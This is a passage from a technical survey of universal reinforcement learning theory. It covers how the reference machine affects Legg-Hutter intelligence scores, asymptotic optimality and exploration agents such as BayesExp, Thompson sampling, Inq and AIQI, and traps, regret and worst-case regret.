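No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because every universal prior gives some weight both to an environment that is heaven from the start and to one that is hell from the start. AIXI has the highest score under its own prior, and an agent that minimises expected reward has the lowest. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing each reward r by 1 − r turns a reward minimiser into a maximiser.

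AIXI is not computable, so no computable policy reaches either extreme exactly. But a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to any policy's score by memorising that policy's first k actions. With γ = 0.9, for example, a program can store a table of what AIXI would do in each situation during the 44 steps of the 99% horizon, then repeat one action forever. Its value differs from AIXI's by less than 0.01 in every environment, so its score does too. If there are two actions and the agent observes only a reward of 0 or 1, the table has about 18 trillion entries. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no practical way to fill it in.

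There can be gaps between the scores that deterministic policies achieve. Leike and Hutter use a prior that gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the remaining 0.001 to an ordinary mixture. A policy that starts with the good action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the bad action scores below 0.001. No deterministic policy scores in between, but a policy that takes the good action with probability 0.3 scores about 0.3.

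Tossing a biased coin once, at the start, to choose between the best policy and the worst can give any score between the lowest and the highest. In this theory, however, a policy only gives action probabilities after each history, so it cannot record the result of the toss. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows that a policy can instead use its own past actions as evidence of how the coin landed. Suppose a fair coin decides between always going left and choosing at random. The combined policy first goes left with probability 3/4. If it did go left, it does so again with probability 5/6, and if it went right, it chooses at random from then on. Its score is the average of the two original policies' scores. Mixing policies can therefore produce the scores in between, but never a score higher than that of the best policy in the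 mixture.

### Changing the prior changes the ranking

Leike and Hutter derived three corollaries about intelligence scores that use a different prior from the agent's. Two rely on the imitation result for dogmatic priors, which shows that for any computable policy, there is an AIXI agent with almost the same value as that policy in every environment.

An AIXI built on one prior can score almost the minimum under another. Let ξ be the prior that defines the score. For any ε > 0, some computable policy scores within ε/2 of the minimum, because a table can store the first k actions of a reward minimiser. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy has a value that differs from the policy's by less than ε/2 in every environment, so it scores within ε of the minimum under ξ.

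For any fixed deterministic AIXI, there is a prior under which it scores at most ε while every policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. The proof doesn't need a dogmatic prior. Let a be the AIXI's first action, and let ν be an environment in which a leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1 − ε and the old mixture a weight of ε. For example, suppose ε = 0.01, and under the old prior the AIXI scored 0.7 and a policy with a different first action scored 0.3. In ν, the AIXI scores 0 and the other policy scores 1, so under the new prior the AIXI scores 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 and the other policy scores 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993.

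| | Value in ν | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed AIXI | 0 | 0.7 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 |
| The other policy | 1 | 0.3 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993 |

The AIXI agent has to be deterministic, because if its first two actions were tied and it tossed a coin between them, it would reach heaven half the time and score about 0.5. Under the new prior, as under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, running each ordinary program takes only about seven extra bits.

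**Any computable policy can have nearly the highest score.** For any such policy, even doing nothing, there is a prior whose AIXI imitates it to within ε in every environment. This AIXI has the highest score under its own prior, so the policy scores less than ε below the highest. The policy's score may still be low. If doing nothing earns little reward in the original mixture, the dogmatic prior makes it nearly the best policy by making the alternatives worse. A different prior can also give it a high score, by putting a weight of 0.99 on an environment where doing nothing at the first step leads to heaven and any other action leads to hell. Under that prior, every policy that does nothing at the first step scores at least 0.99.

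The buddy environments extend this to any pair of policies. If two deterministic policies first differ at step 3 and γ = 0.9, each policy scores 0.81 higher than the other in its own buddy environment. Under a prior that gives that environment a weight of 0.99, the policy still scores at least 0.79 higher. So if two policies differ while reward is still available, no ranking of them holds under every universal prior.

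A weak form of invariance remains. Li and Teng calculate that changing the universal machine multiplies an environment's prior weight by at most 4^c, where c is the constant in the invariance theorem. In their bound for learned predictors, this factor multiplies an approximation error that better training can reduce, so the guarantee keeps its form. The same factor limits how much a Legg-Hutter score can grow when the machine changes, but when c = 7 the factor is 16,384, which gives no useful limit because scores can't exceed 1.

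### Fixing one reference machine

One reply is to agree on a machine and accept that scores are relative to it. Legg and Veness tried this with BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They generated environments by writing random programs, which made shorter programs more likely, and discarded those that ran too long. They then averaged each agent's reward over many samples, 10,000 in most tests.

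In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected. From worst to best, they were random behaviour, an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard learning method), and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or the order in which it outputs observation and reward, gave qualitatively the same results.

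This is good evidence that an ordinary machine can produce sensible scores for ordinary agents. It is weaker evidence about how much the choice of machine matters, since the variants all came from one language and none was designed to favour a particular policy. Legg and Veness call the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, and describe their experiment as a single data point. They also expect a machine like LISP to favour agents that are good with lists, and one like Prolog to favour agents that are good with logical rules.

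Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this dependence could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. If the machine made chess environments the easiest to program, the score would measure chess ability. Accepting this defence means giving up a single universal score, and a number then means little unless one also names the machine. By the same reasoning, a machine on which doing nothing scores highest would also measure a kind of intelligence, though not a kind of any interest.

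*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine for induction, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If the machines used in the paper's proofs all have short interpreters on it, the constants in the theorems stay small and the exact choice matters little. Agreeing on a machine would also make Legg-Hutter scores comparable. But seven bits were enough to reverse the scores in the table, so small constants don't make these scores insensitive to the choice of machine.

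Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine for a related test, in which a system has to continue a sequence. An item's difficulty is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the pattern to the language model, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to produce the continuation. "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is a short program for such a machine, because information about the countries is already in the model. With a 14-billion-parameter model as the reference, difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the performance of twelve language models. Using a language model as the reference openly ties the measure to human culture instead of seeking a neutral machine. The test also avoids the problem of exploration, because the systems only predict. Legg and Veness had criticised an earlier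 version for being limited to prediction, arguing that a complete test of intelligence has to be interactive.

### Symmetric priors

Another reply is to restrict which machines are acceptable. In Legg and Veness's test, rewards can be negative, and the first bit of each program determines whether their sign is reversed. Every environment then has an equally likely mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. A random policy gains as much in one as it loses in the other, so it scores 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is equivalent to 1/2 on the scale from 0 to 1, which Leike and Hutter call a natural score for a random policy.

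Alexander and Hutter developed this into a general condition. A machine is symmetric if each environment has the same Kolmogorov complexity as its mirror image. They proved that if a policy scores s on such a machine, its counterpart, which treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards, scores −s. A policy that ignores rewards is its own counterpart, so it must score 0. Alexander and colleagues later proved the converse for all weighted scores of this kind. If every policy that is its own counterpart scores 0, then swapping rewards and punishments always reverses the sign of a policy's score. They proved this by mixing a policy with its counterpart in equal parts. The mixture is its own counterpart and scores 0, so the two policies' scores must sum to 0.

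By symmetry, doing nothing scores 1/2, so it can be nearly the best policy only if the prior makes all policies score nearly the same. This happens, for example, when the prior gives most of its weight to environments where the reward never changes.

The scores of policies that respond to rewards can still depend on which symmetric prior is used. Suppose a policy goes left at the second step if the first reward was 0.1, and right if it was −0.1. In one environment, the first reward is always 0.1, and then going left gives −1 forever and going right gives 1 forever. In its mirror image, the first reward is −0.1, and then left gives 1 forever and right gives −1 forever. The policy makes the wrong choice in both. With γ = 0.9, its average value over the two environments is −0.90, while a policy with the opposite reactions gets 0.90. On the scale from 0 to 1, these are 0.05 and 0.95. Alexander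 and Hutter note that one can build a symmetric machine on which a chosen environment and its mirror image determine most of the score, so a symmetric prior can rank either policy higher.

The condition also excludes few machines in practice. Alexander and Hutter's proof turns any universal machine into a symmetric one by adding a single bit to each program, as long as the encoding of histories meets a mild technical requirement. They sketch a similar construction that removes any preference between names for the actions, provided the names stay the same for the agent's whole life. This would rule out the environment ν, which singles out one first action, but not an environment that punishes the agent for repeating its first action, whichever action that was.

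### The score in recent work

Some recent criticism targets the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any such weighting assumes one can compare performance across environments and add it up into one number. An earlier paper, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The choice of machine determines which environments fall in that lower range.

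*From AGI to ASI*, by Google DeepMind researchers including Legg and Hutter, uses the score to support its continuum of machine intelligence, on which artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies well above human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper says this use is "not literal". It defines AGI by the performance of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI by that of large groups of experts across virtually all areas of human activity. The corollaries don't affect these definitions, which don't need a universal machine. But the claim that AIXI is the endpoint of the continuum depends on the choice of universal machine, because the same AIXI may score almost nothing under another prior.

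The report acknowledges that in practice the choice of machine "may have impact beyond a theoretical nuisance". As a remedy, it suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximately universal predictor or agent on it. The data would then take over the role of the reference machine, and whoever selects the sources would in effect choose the weights.

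## Long-run guarantees that hold for every prior

A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if it eventually does as well as possible in every environment of the class, however little weight the prior gives that environment. Unlike the Legg-Hutter ranking of policies, this criterion does not depend on the prior's weights. Pareto optimality does not depend on them either, but every policy satisfies it when the class is rich. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only proposed criterion for general reinforcement learning that is both objective and nontrivial. Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, but some other agents are.

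### Four kinds of convergence

Suppose the agent follows policy π in environment μ. After each history h, one can compare the best value still available with the value of π:

gap(h) = V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h).

A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if this gap goes to 0 in every environment of the class, along the histories the policy produces. The gap can be random, so there are four ways to define its convergence to 0.

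| Kind | What has to go to 0 |
|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 |
| In mean | The expected gap |
| In probability | The probability that the gap exceeds ε, for every ε > 0 |
| Weak | The average of the gaps at all steps so far, with probability 1 |

Strong optimality implies the other three. Optimality in mean and optimality in probability are equivalent because the gap always lies between 0 and 1. Neither implies weak optimality or follows from it.

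A bandit with one arm that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0 shows why. If a policy pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its average gap goes to 0. But with γ = 0.9 the gap is at least 0.1 at each of those steps, and since nothing is random, the expected gap does not go to 0. Suppose instead that the agent divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and spends all of block n on the bad arm with probability 1/n. The expected gap goes to 0. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent spends infinitely many blocks on the bad arm. Each of these blocks makes up about half of all steps so far, so the average gap keeps returning to about 1/2.

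### Why exploration can never end

Leike illustrates the main difficulty with an example in which a path unlocks at an unknown time. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and going left always gives a reward of 0.05. Going right gives no reward for 22 steps, which carry about 90% of the total discount weight. In one environment, the path to the right never leads to a reward. In each of the others, it unlocks at some step k, and from then on an agent that goes right 22 times in a row receives a reward of 1 on every later step.

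Going left forever is worth 0.05, and a trip along an unlocked path is worth 0.9²², or about 0.098. An agent that makes its last full trip before step k never finds out that the path has opened, so it gets about half of what it could. Shorter trips don't help, because 21 steps to the right look the same in all environments. Since the path may open at any time, the agent has to explore infinitely often, for a whole effective horizon each time.

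If the path never opens, an agent committed to a full exploratory trip has a value of only about 0.005 when it sets out, so its gap is 0.045. If it keeps committing to such trips, the gap cannot go to 0.

### What no deterministic policy can do

Lattimore and Hutter used this conflict to prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discounting scheme. In their first environment, the two actions are up, which pays 1/2, and down, which pays 0. With γ = 0.9, the next three steps account for 27% of the discounted reward, so a policy about to play down three times in a row has a value of at most 0.365. The value of a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must approach 1/2, so after some step T the policy never plays down three times in a row.

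The second environment is identical until T. From then on, the third consecutive down and every later down give a reward of 1. The policy never plays those three downs, so it receives the same rewards as in the first environment and its value is at most 1/2. Playing down forever has value 0.81. Other discounting schemes need a different number of downs, but the gap between the two values is always at least 1/4. Kim and Lee point out that deterministic policies therefore fail even if one tolerates a permanent gap of any size below 1/4.

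Two further results concern weak optimality.

**No computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal.** An environment can run the policy's own program and give a reward of 0 for the action the policy chooses and 1 for any other, so the gap from optimal is 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter do not find this very worrying, because such an environment is about as complex as the policy itself and would mainly arise if the world were adversarial.

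**No deterministic policy is weakly optimal if the horizon grows too fast.** Lattimore and Hutter prove this for the scheme in which the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). An agent that starts exploring at step t then has to continue until about step 2t. By then it has spent about half of all its steps on that exploration, so its average gap from the optimal value does not converge to zero.

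Under geometric discounting, they did find a policy that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. It lists these environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were true. At step t, it also starts a burst of about log t random actions with probability 1/t. With natural logarithms, the bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps on average. But they keep occurring and getting longer, so the agent eventually tries any plan that would reveal a serious error in its current model.

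### Adding exploration to a Bayesian agent

A similar addition lets a Bayesian agent overcome a dogmatic prior. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore developed, usually takes the Bayes-optimal action. It also calculates the expected information gain from exploring, which is how far it expects its beliefs to move. Whenever this gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold, the agent follows the most informative policy it can find for an effective horizon.

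Suppose that a dogmatic prior for π gives the punishing twins a weight of 0.9, and that any departure from π would show whether the environment is a twin. A departure then has an expected information gain of at least 0.47 bits. This gain does not shrink while the agent follows π, because following π leaves the weight of the twins unchanged. BayesExp therefore departs from π once its exploration threshold falls below the gain. If the environment is not a twin, the agent recovers its ordinary beliefs, but if it is, the departure sends the agent to hell. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous.

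BayesExp is weakly optimal in any countable class of environments, provided the horizon grows more slowly than time itself.

Thompson sampling, mentioned earlier as a remedy for dogmatic priors, explores less deliberately. The agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proved that this method is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class, with no condition on how the horizon grows.

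The idea behind the result is easiest to see in deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it earns less than predicted and that environment loses weight. An environment that predicts too little reward may keep its weight when drawn, because following its best policy need not reveal anything better. It loses weight when the agent draws a more accurate environment and earns more than the first one predicted. The weight of the true environment never goes to 0, so the agent keeps drawing accurate environments.

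Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to each environment it draws. In Leike's counterexample, an unlocking path takes two steps to the right. If the path never opens, the best move after one unrewarded step is to turn back, but an agent that has drawn an environment with an open path takes the second step. With γ = 0.9, its value after the first step is 0.045 below optimal, and this happens infinitely often.

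Both agents give up some reward to be independent of the prior. In another of Leike's examples, the first of 101 arms gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. The agent doesn't know which arm gives 1. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 chooses the first arm. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other arms, on average, to gain an extra 0.01.

### A random agent that is strongly optimal

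A table in Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible and cites Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. That entry is wrong as a general statement because the theorem covers only deterministic policies, as Leike stressed a year later. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that an agent that acts partly at random can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon is bounded.

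Randomness helps because a policy's value is an average over what the agent might do next. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores infinitely often, yet its gap can still go to 0 because the probability of exploring at any given step shrinks toward 0.

Longer trips require the probability of going right to fall more slowly. To complete infinitely many 22-step trips without ever committing to one, an agent could go right at step t with probability t^(−1/22). The chance of 22 such moves in a row is then about 1/t. The probability of going right goes to 0, but it is still 53% at step one million and does not drop to 10% until step 10²².

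The agent in the 2019 paper, called Inq (for "inquisitive"), explores more when it expects to learn more. For every length m, it considers the m-step expedition with the highest expected information gain, including expeditions it could have begun a few steps earlier. At each step, it takes the next action of a given expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. Because it chooses again at every step, it can abandon an expedition partway through.

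The proof needs a prior with finite entropy, so that the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by making the usual preference for short programs slightly stronger. The probability of exploring then goes to 0, which can happen only if the agent would learn almost nothing more from even the most informative expeditions. Its predictions are therefore nearly correct for every possible course of action over any fixed number of steps. If the horizon is bounded, this is enough for the agent to choose nearly the best action.

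Inq is not computable. Cohen and colleagues note that a small change extends the proof against computable deterministic policies to random ones, so no computable agent could have this guarantee in the class of all computable environments. They also tentatively suspect that strong optimality is impossible when the horizon grows without limit.

In tests on small grid mazes, an approximation of Inq performed about as well as BayesExp. It matched Thompson sampling on a 10-by-10 grid and beat it on a 20-by-20 grid. Thompson sampling probably did worse on the larger grid because it often drew a maze whose reward was beyond the six steps it could plan ahead, and then moved at random instead of exploring new squares.

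### AIQI: strong optimality up to a tolerance

Unlike Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, maintains no explicit model of the environment. It predicts the discounted reward that will follow each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random with a fixed probability τ. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI is *strongly asymptotically ε-optimal*, meaning that with probability 1 its gap eventually stays below any level greater than ε. One can make ε arbitrarily small but not 0, because the random actions never stop.

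The choice of ε determines the agent's settings. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires the agent to choose randomly at most once per thousand steps on average and to predict its rewards at least 66 steps ahead.

The main assumption is a *grain of truth*, which means that the agent's set of predictors includes the one that correctly describes its future rewards. These rewards depend on the agent's own policy, which in turn depends on its predictors, so the condition is circular. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. The main proof assumes geometric discounting, and an appendix extends it to schemes that discount faster.

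They also show that any policy with this guarantee is eventually within about ε of Bayes-optimal for every mixture over the same class, so the choice of prior stops mattering once the agent has explored enough. By Orseau's theorem, a Bayes-optimal policy need not have this guarantee.

### When a Bayesian agent needs no help

In some classes of environments, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly optimal for every prior without added exploration. This follows from Hutter's *self-optimizing theorem*. Suppose some policy produces a history in environment μ, and let πₜ be a policy the agent could switch to at step t. If the gap of πₜ goes to 0 along this history in every environment of the class, then the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in μ also goes to 0 along this history.

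The proof compares weighted averages. After every history h, the Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average gap under the posterior weights, so

w(μ | h) · gap(h) ≤ Σ w(ν | h) · (V*(ν, h) − V(πₜ, ν, h)).

Here gap(h) is the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in μ. The right-hand side goes to 0 by assumption. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment does not go to 0, so the gap must go to 0.

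Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion, because readers can easily overlook which policy produced the history. If a thorough explorer produced it, the theorem shows only that a Bayesian agent could take over successfully from that explorer. Any conclusion about a Bayesian agent acting alone requires checking the condition on that agent's own histories.

The condition holds for all histories, for example, in *ergodic* finite Markov decision processes, where the agent can always get back to every situation, if the horizon grows without limit. Here πₜ can ignore everything before step t and explore from scratch. Suppose this takes 1,000 steps and the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). An agent that starts exploring at step 1,000 loses at most half of its remaining discounted reward, but one that starts at step 1,000,000 loses at most 0.1%. The loss goes to 0 as t grows, so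 the Bayes-optimal agent's gap does too, even if its prior is dogmatic.

Under geometric discounting, the 1,000 steps always carry the same share of the remaining discount weight, and a dogmatic prior can still lock the agent in. The theorem also gives no guarantee for AIXI, because AIXI's class includes environments with traps. AIQI lacks this property of Bayesian agents. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to take over from another policy even where some agent could, because it learns the value of the other policy's behaviour instead of its own.

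### Any finite delay is allowed

Asymptotic optimality does not constrain an agent's behavior over any finite number of steps. An agent could act badly for a billion steps, then switch to Inq, and still be strongly asymptotically optimal.

The prior can therefore determine how an asymptotically optimal agent behaves for a very long time. Suppose Thompson sampling starts with a dogmatic prior with ε = 2⁻²⁰, and the agent would leave π whenever it drew an ordinary environment. This happens about once in a million draws. If each draw lasts 44 steps, the 99% horizon for γ = 0.9, the agent follows π for about 46 million steps on average before it first departs. Rewards that far ahead have almost no discounted value at the start.

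Leike sees a tension between discounting, which favours the present, and a standard that concerns only the distant future. A guarantee that takes effect by a fixed time would be better, but none is possible in the class of all computable environments without further assumptions, since a new path may open at any time. Stronger guarantees are possible in smaller classes. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, studies agents that act on the most favourable hypothesis they have not yet ruled out. For deterministic environments, it bounds the number of steps at which such an agent falls short of the best value by more than a given amount.

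### Traps satisfy the criterion

The gap compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, not from where it started. In hell every policy has value 0, so the gap is 0. Cohen and colleagues count an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives no reward afterwards as asymptotically optimal, though "not very useful".

An asymptotically optimal agent also has a reason to enter traps, because any of them might contain a large reward. Leike summarises the problem in a sentence credited to Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

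Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) made this precise in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Suppose an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, and its true environment is one of them. Suppose also that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not approach 1, though occasional rewards of 1 are allowed. Then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

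An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation where following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would bring about the event with at least some fixed positive probability. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible.

The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent must follow every computable policy for m steps infinitely often from a recurring situation. Suppose it follows one of them only seven times. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth attempt, which leads to heaven. The agent never makes that attempt, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second environment, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value stays large at infinitely many steps, because the agent could reach heaven but its own value stays below 1. This contradicts strong optimality.

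So if a recurring opportunity has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent keeps taking it. Its chance of survival is below 1% after 459 attempts and approaches 0 as the attempts continue. The agent can escape destruction only if such opportunities stop recurring, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, but only for opportunities that arise in a fixed share of all steps, however small. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything in this way, even without the assumption about heaven.

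The theorem does not cover AIQI, which is optimal only up to a tolerance. But AIQI takes each action with at least a fixed positive probability at every step, so it also carries out every dangerous plan of fixed length infinitely often if the opportunity keeps recurring.

"Incapacitated" is the more debatable half of the conclusion. If the only hazard is a cliff, a fence around it would prevent a fatal fall without disabling the agent. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to be unable to reach any state of destruction. A person can do serious harm with a pen, so someone who can find no way to come to harm must be severely restricted. This argument is plausible in a world full of hazards, but it depends on what the world is like and is not part of the theorem.

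The same theorem implies that a dogmatic prior cannot permanently keep a strongly optimal agent away from an action. The agent will still take that action infinitely often if suitable opportunities keep recurring. This applies to harmless and harmful prohibitions alike, because the guarantee does not depend on the prior. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high.

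An agent called Mentee has a weaker guarantee and leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a trusted human. Mentee hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and otherwise maximises expected reward. If its horizon is bounded, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control goes to 0. Both the safety of its exploration and its protection against a bad prior depend on the mentor. If the mentor also always follows π, a dogmatic prior can keep Mentee on π forever without violating the guarantee.

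## Regret, worst cases and irreversible mistakes

Asymptotic optimality ignores what an agent has already lost. Regret counts those losses, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the very beginning. Leike defines the regret of a policy π after m steps as

R(m) = highest expected total reward of any policy − expected total reward of π

where both totals cover the first m steps in the true environment, without discounting. Regret is *sublinear* if R(m)/m goes to 0, so that the average loss per step vanishes. A class of environments counts as learnable if some policy has sublinear regret in every environment of the class. This standard doesn't use prior weights.

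Bandits are learnable because the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee over m steps with k arms grows only like √(km). For ten arms and a million steps, this is about 3,000, or 0.3% of the highest possible total reward. In finite Markov decision processes with S situations and A actions, the smallest guaranteed regret grows at least like √(SAdm), where d is the diameter, the average number of steps an agent needs to get from one situation to any other. A trap makes the diameter infinite because the agent can never leave it.

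### A first step to heaven or hell

Leike shows the effect of traps with two environments, an example that goes back to Hutter. In E₁, going left at the first step leads to hell and going right leads to heaven. In E₂, the outcomes are swapped.

| Policy at the first step | Regret in E₁ | Regret in E₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Left | m | 0 |
| Right | 0 | m |
| Left with probability p | pm | (1 − p)m |

The two regrets in the last row add up to m, so every policy loses at least half of all reward in one of the two environments. No policy has sublinear regret in both, or in every environment of a class that contains both. Randomness, which made strong asymptotic optimality possible, only divides the loss between the two environments here. Learning does not help either, because the agent must choose before it has observed anything and cannot undo the choice. A Bayesian agent chooses the action that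 its prior favors. If the prior gives E₁ a weight of 0.6, the agent goes right and expects to lose 0.4 per step.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two common ways around this problem. One is to assume that the environment has no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or judge the agent in each episode by what was still possible at its start. Without resets, an agent that falls into a trap in episode 5 has no regret in episode 6, because no agent could do better from inside the trap. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for this kind of regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

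### Environments that allow recovery

Leike's thesis links regret to asymptotic optimality through a condition called *recoverability*. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start, while another follows the worst policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t on goes to 0 as t grows. An agent may still lose reward by making mistakes, but the loss from a late mistake must be almost nothing relative to the reward that still counts.

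Leike proves that if a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in a recoverable environment, its regret there is sublinear. The theorem also needs three conditions on discounting:

- Every step has a positive weight. Otherwise the agent could throw away all reward at the steps that don't count.
- The weights never increase over time. If they went up and down, the agent could make its expensive mistakes at the steps with little weight.
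- The effective horizon grows more slowly than time. If it grew in proportion to time, each exploration lasting a whole horizon could cost a fixed share of all the reward so far.

Geometric discounting satisfies all three, but it makes recoverability very hard. Suppose a wrong move can leave the agent ten unrewarded steps away from a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 65% of the remaining discounted reward over those ten steps, however old it is. So this environment isn't recoverable, even though the agent can always get back. Leike suggests a discount that falls more slowly, giving step t the weight e^(−√t)/√t, so the horizon grows without limit but more slowly than time.

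| Step at which the ten-step return begins | Share lost, γ = 0.9 | Share lost, slower scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 65% | 0.5% |

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so under such a scheme it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. This holds for every prior that gives all environments in the class positive weight, although a dogmatic prior can again cause a very long delay.

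The converse is false. A bandit policy that pulls a worthless arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses 20 rewards in its first million steps, but it is not asymptotically optimal in mean under geometric discounting.

In an environment that is not recoverable, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret, because it maximises discounted reward while regret is measured in undiscounted reward. Suppose one initial choice pays 1 for ten steps and then 0 forever, and another pays 0.5 forever. With γ = 0.9, the first choice has a normalised discounted value of about 0.65 and the second has 0.5, so the informed agent takes the first. After m ≥ 20 steps it has collected 10 in total, while the second choice would have paid m/2, so its regret is m/2 − 10.

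### The worst possible environment

Another way to avoid prior weights is to judge each policy by its result in the worst environment of the class. Applied to value, this test is as uninformative as Pareto optimality. If the class contains an environment that is hell from the start, every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Leaving out hell changes little, because the class of all computable environments also contains one that gives a reward of 0.001 at every step whatever the agent does, so no policy can have a worst-case value above 0.001.

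Taking the worst case over a smaller set avoids this, but it can still make an agent too cautious. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which maximising the worst-case return did more harm than good.

**Worst-case regret** is a better candidate. Regret here is the best possible value from the first step minus the policy's value, so it lies between 0 and 1. The best policy by this criterion is the one whose largest regret is as small as possible. Environments that are hell under every policy no longer decide the result, because no policy has any regret in them. In the heaven-or-hell pair, the best policy tosses a fair coin at the first step, which gives a regret of 1/2 in both environments.

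One can calculate the answer directly for the class of all computable environments with two actions. This class includes environments that each have a secret sequence of actions. The reward is 1 until the agent's first mismatch with the sequence and 0 from then on. An agent that knew the sequence would have value 1.

For any policy, there is a sequence on which it does badly. At each step, let the next secret action be one that the policy takes with probability at most 1/2, given that it has matched so far. Then the agent still matches after t steps with probability at most 2^(−t), and its value is at most

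Σ (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) 2^(−t) = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ).

Its regret is therefore at least 1 − (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which equals 1/(2 − γ). If the sequence isn't computable, a program can store its first k actions and continue with "left" forever. A large enough k makes the effect on the result arbitrarily small.

| Step | Share of the discounted total (γ = 0.9) | Highest chance of still matching | Contribution to value |
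|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1/2 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 1/4 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 1/8 | 0.010 |
| 4 and later | 0.729 | 1/16 and falling | 0.008 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.091 |

So with γ = 0.9, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least about 0.91.

An agent that chooses each action by tossing a fair coin achieves this minimum. In any environment with two actions, its first t actions match those of the best policy with probability 2^(−t), so it collects at least that fraction of the best policy's expected reward at step t. Its loss at step t is at most 1 − 2^(−t) times that step's share of the discounted total, and these losses add up to at most 1/(2 − γ).

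This standard distinguishes between policies and doesn't depend on prior weights. Every deterministic policy has a worst-case regret of 1, because some secret sequence starts with the other action. But the standard favours useless behaviour. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. An agent that picks its first arm at random, stays if it gets 1 and otherwise switches has a value of 0.95, while the coin-tosser has 0.5. Yet the sensible agent has a higher worst-case regret, 0.95 against 0.91, because a secret sequence may require it to switch after a success.

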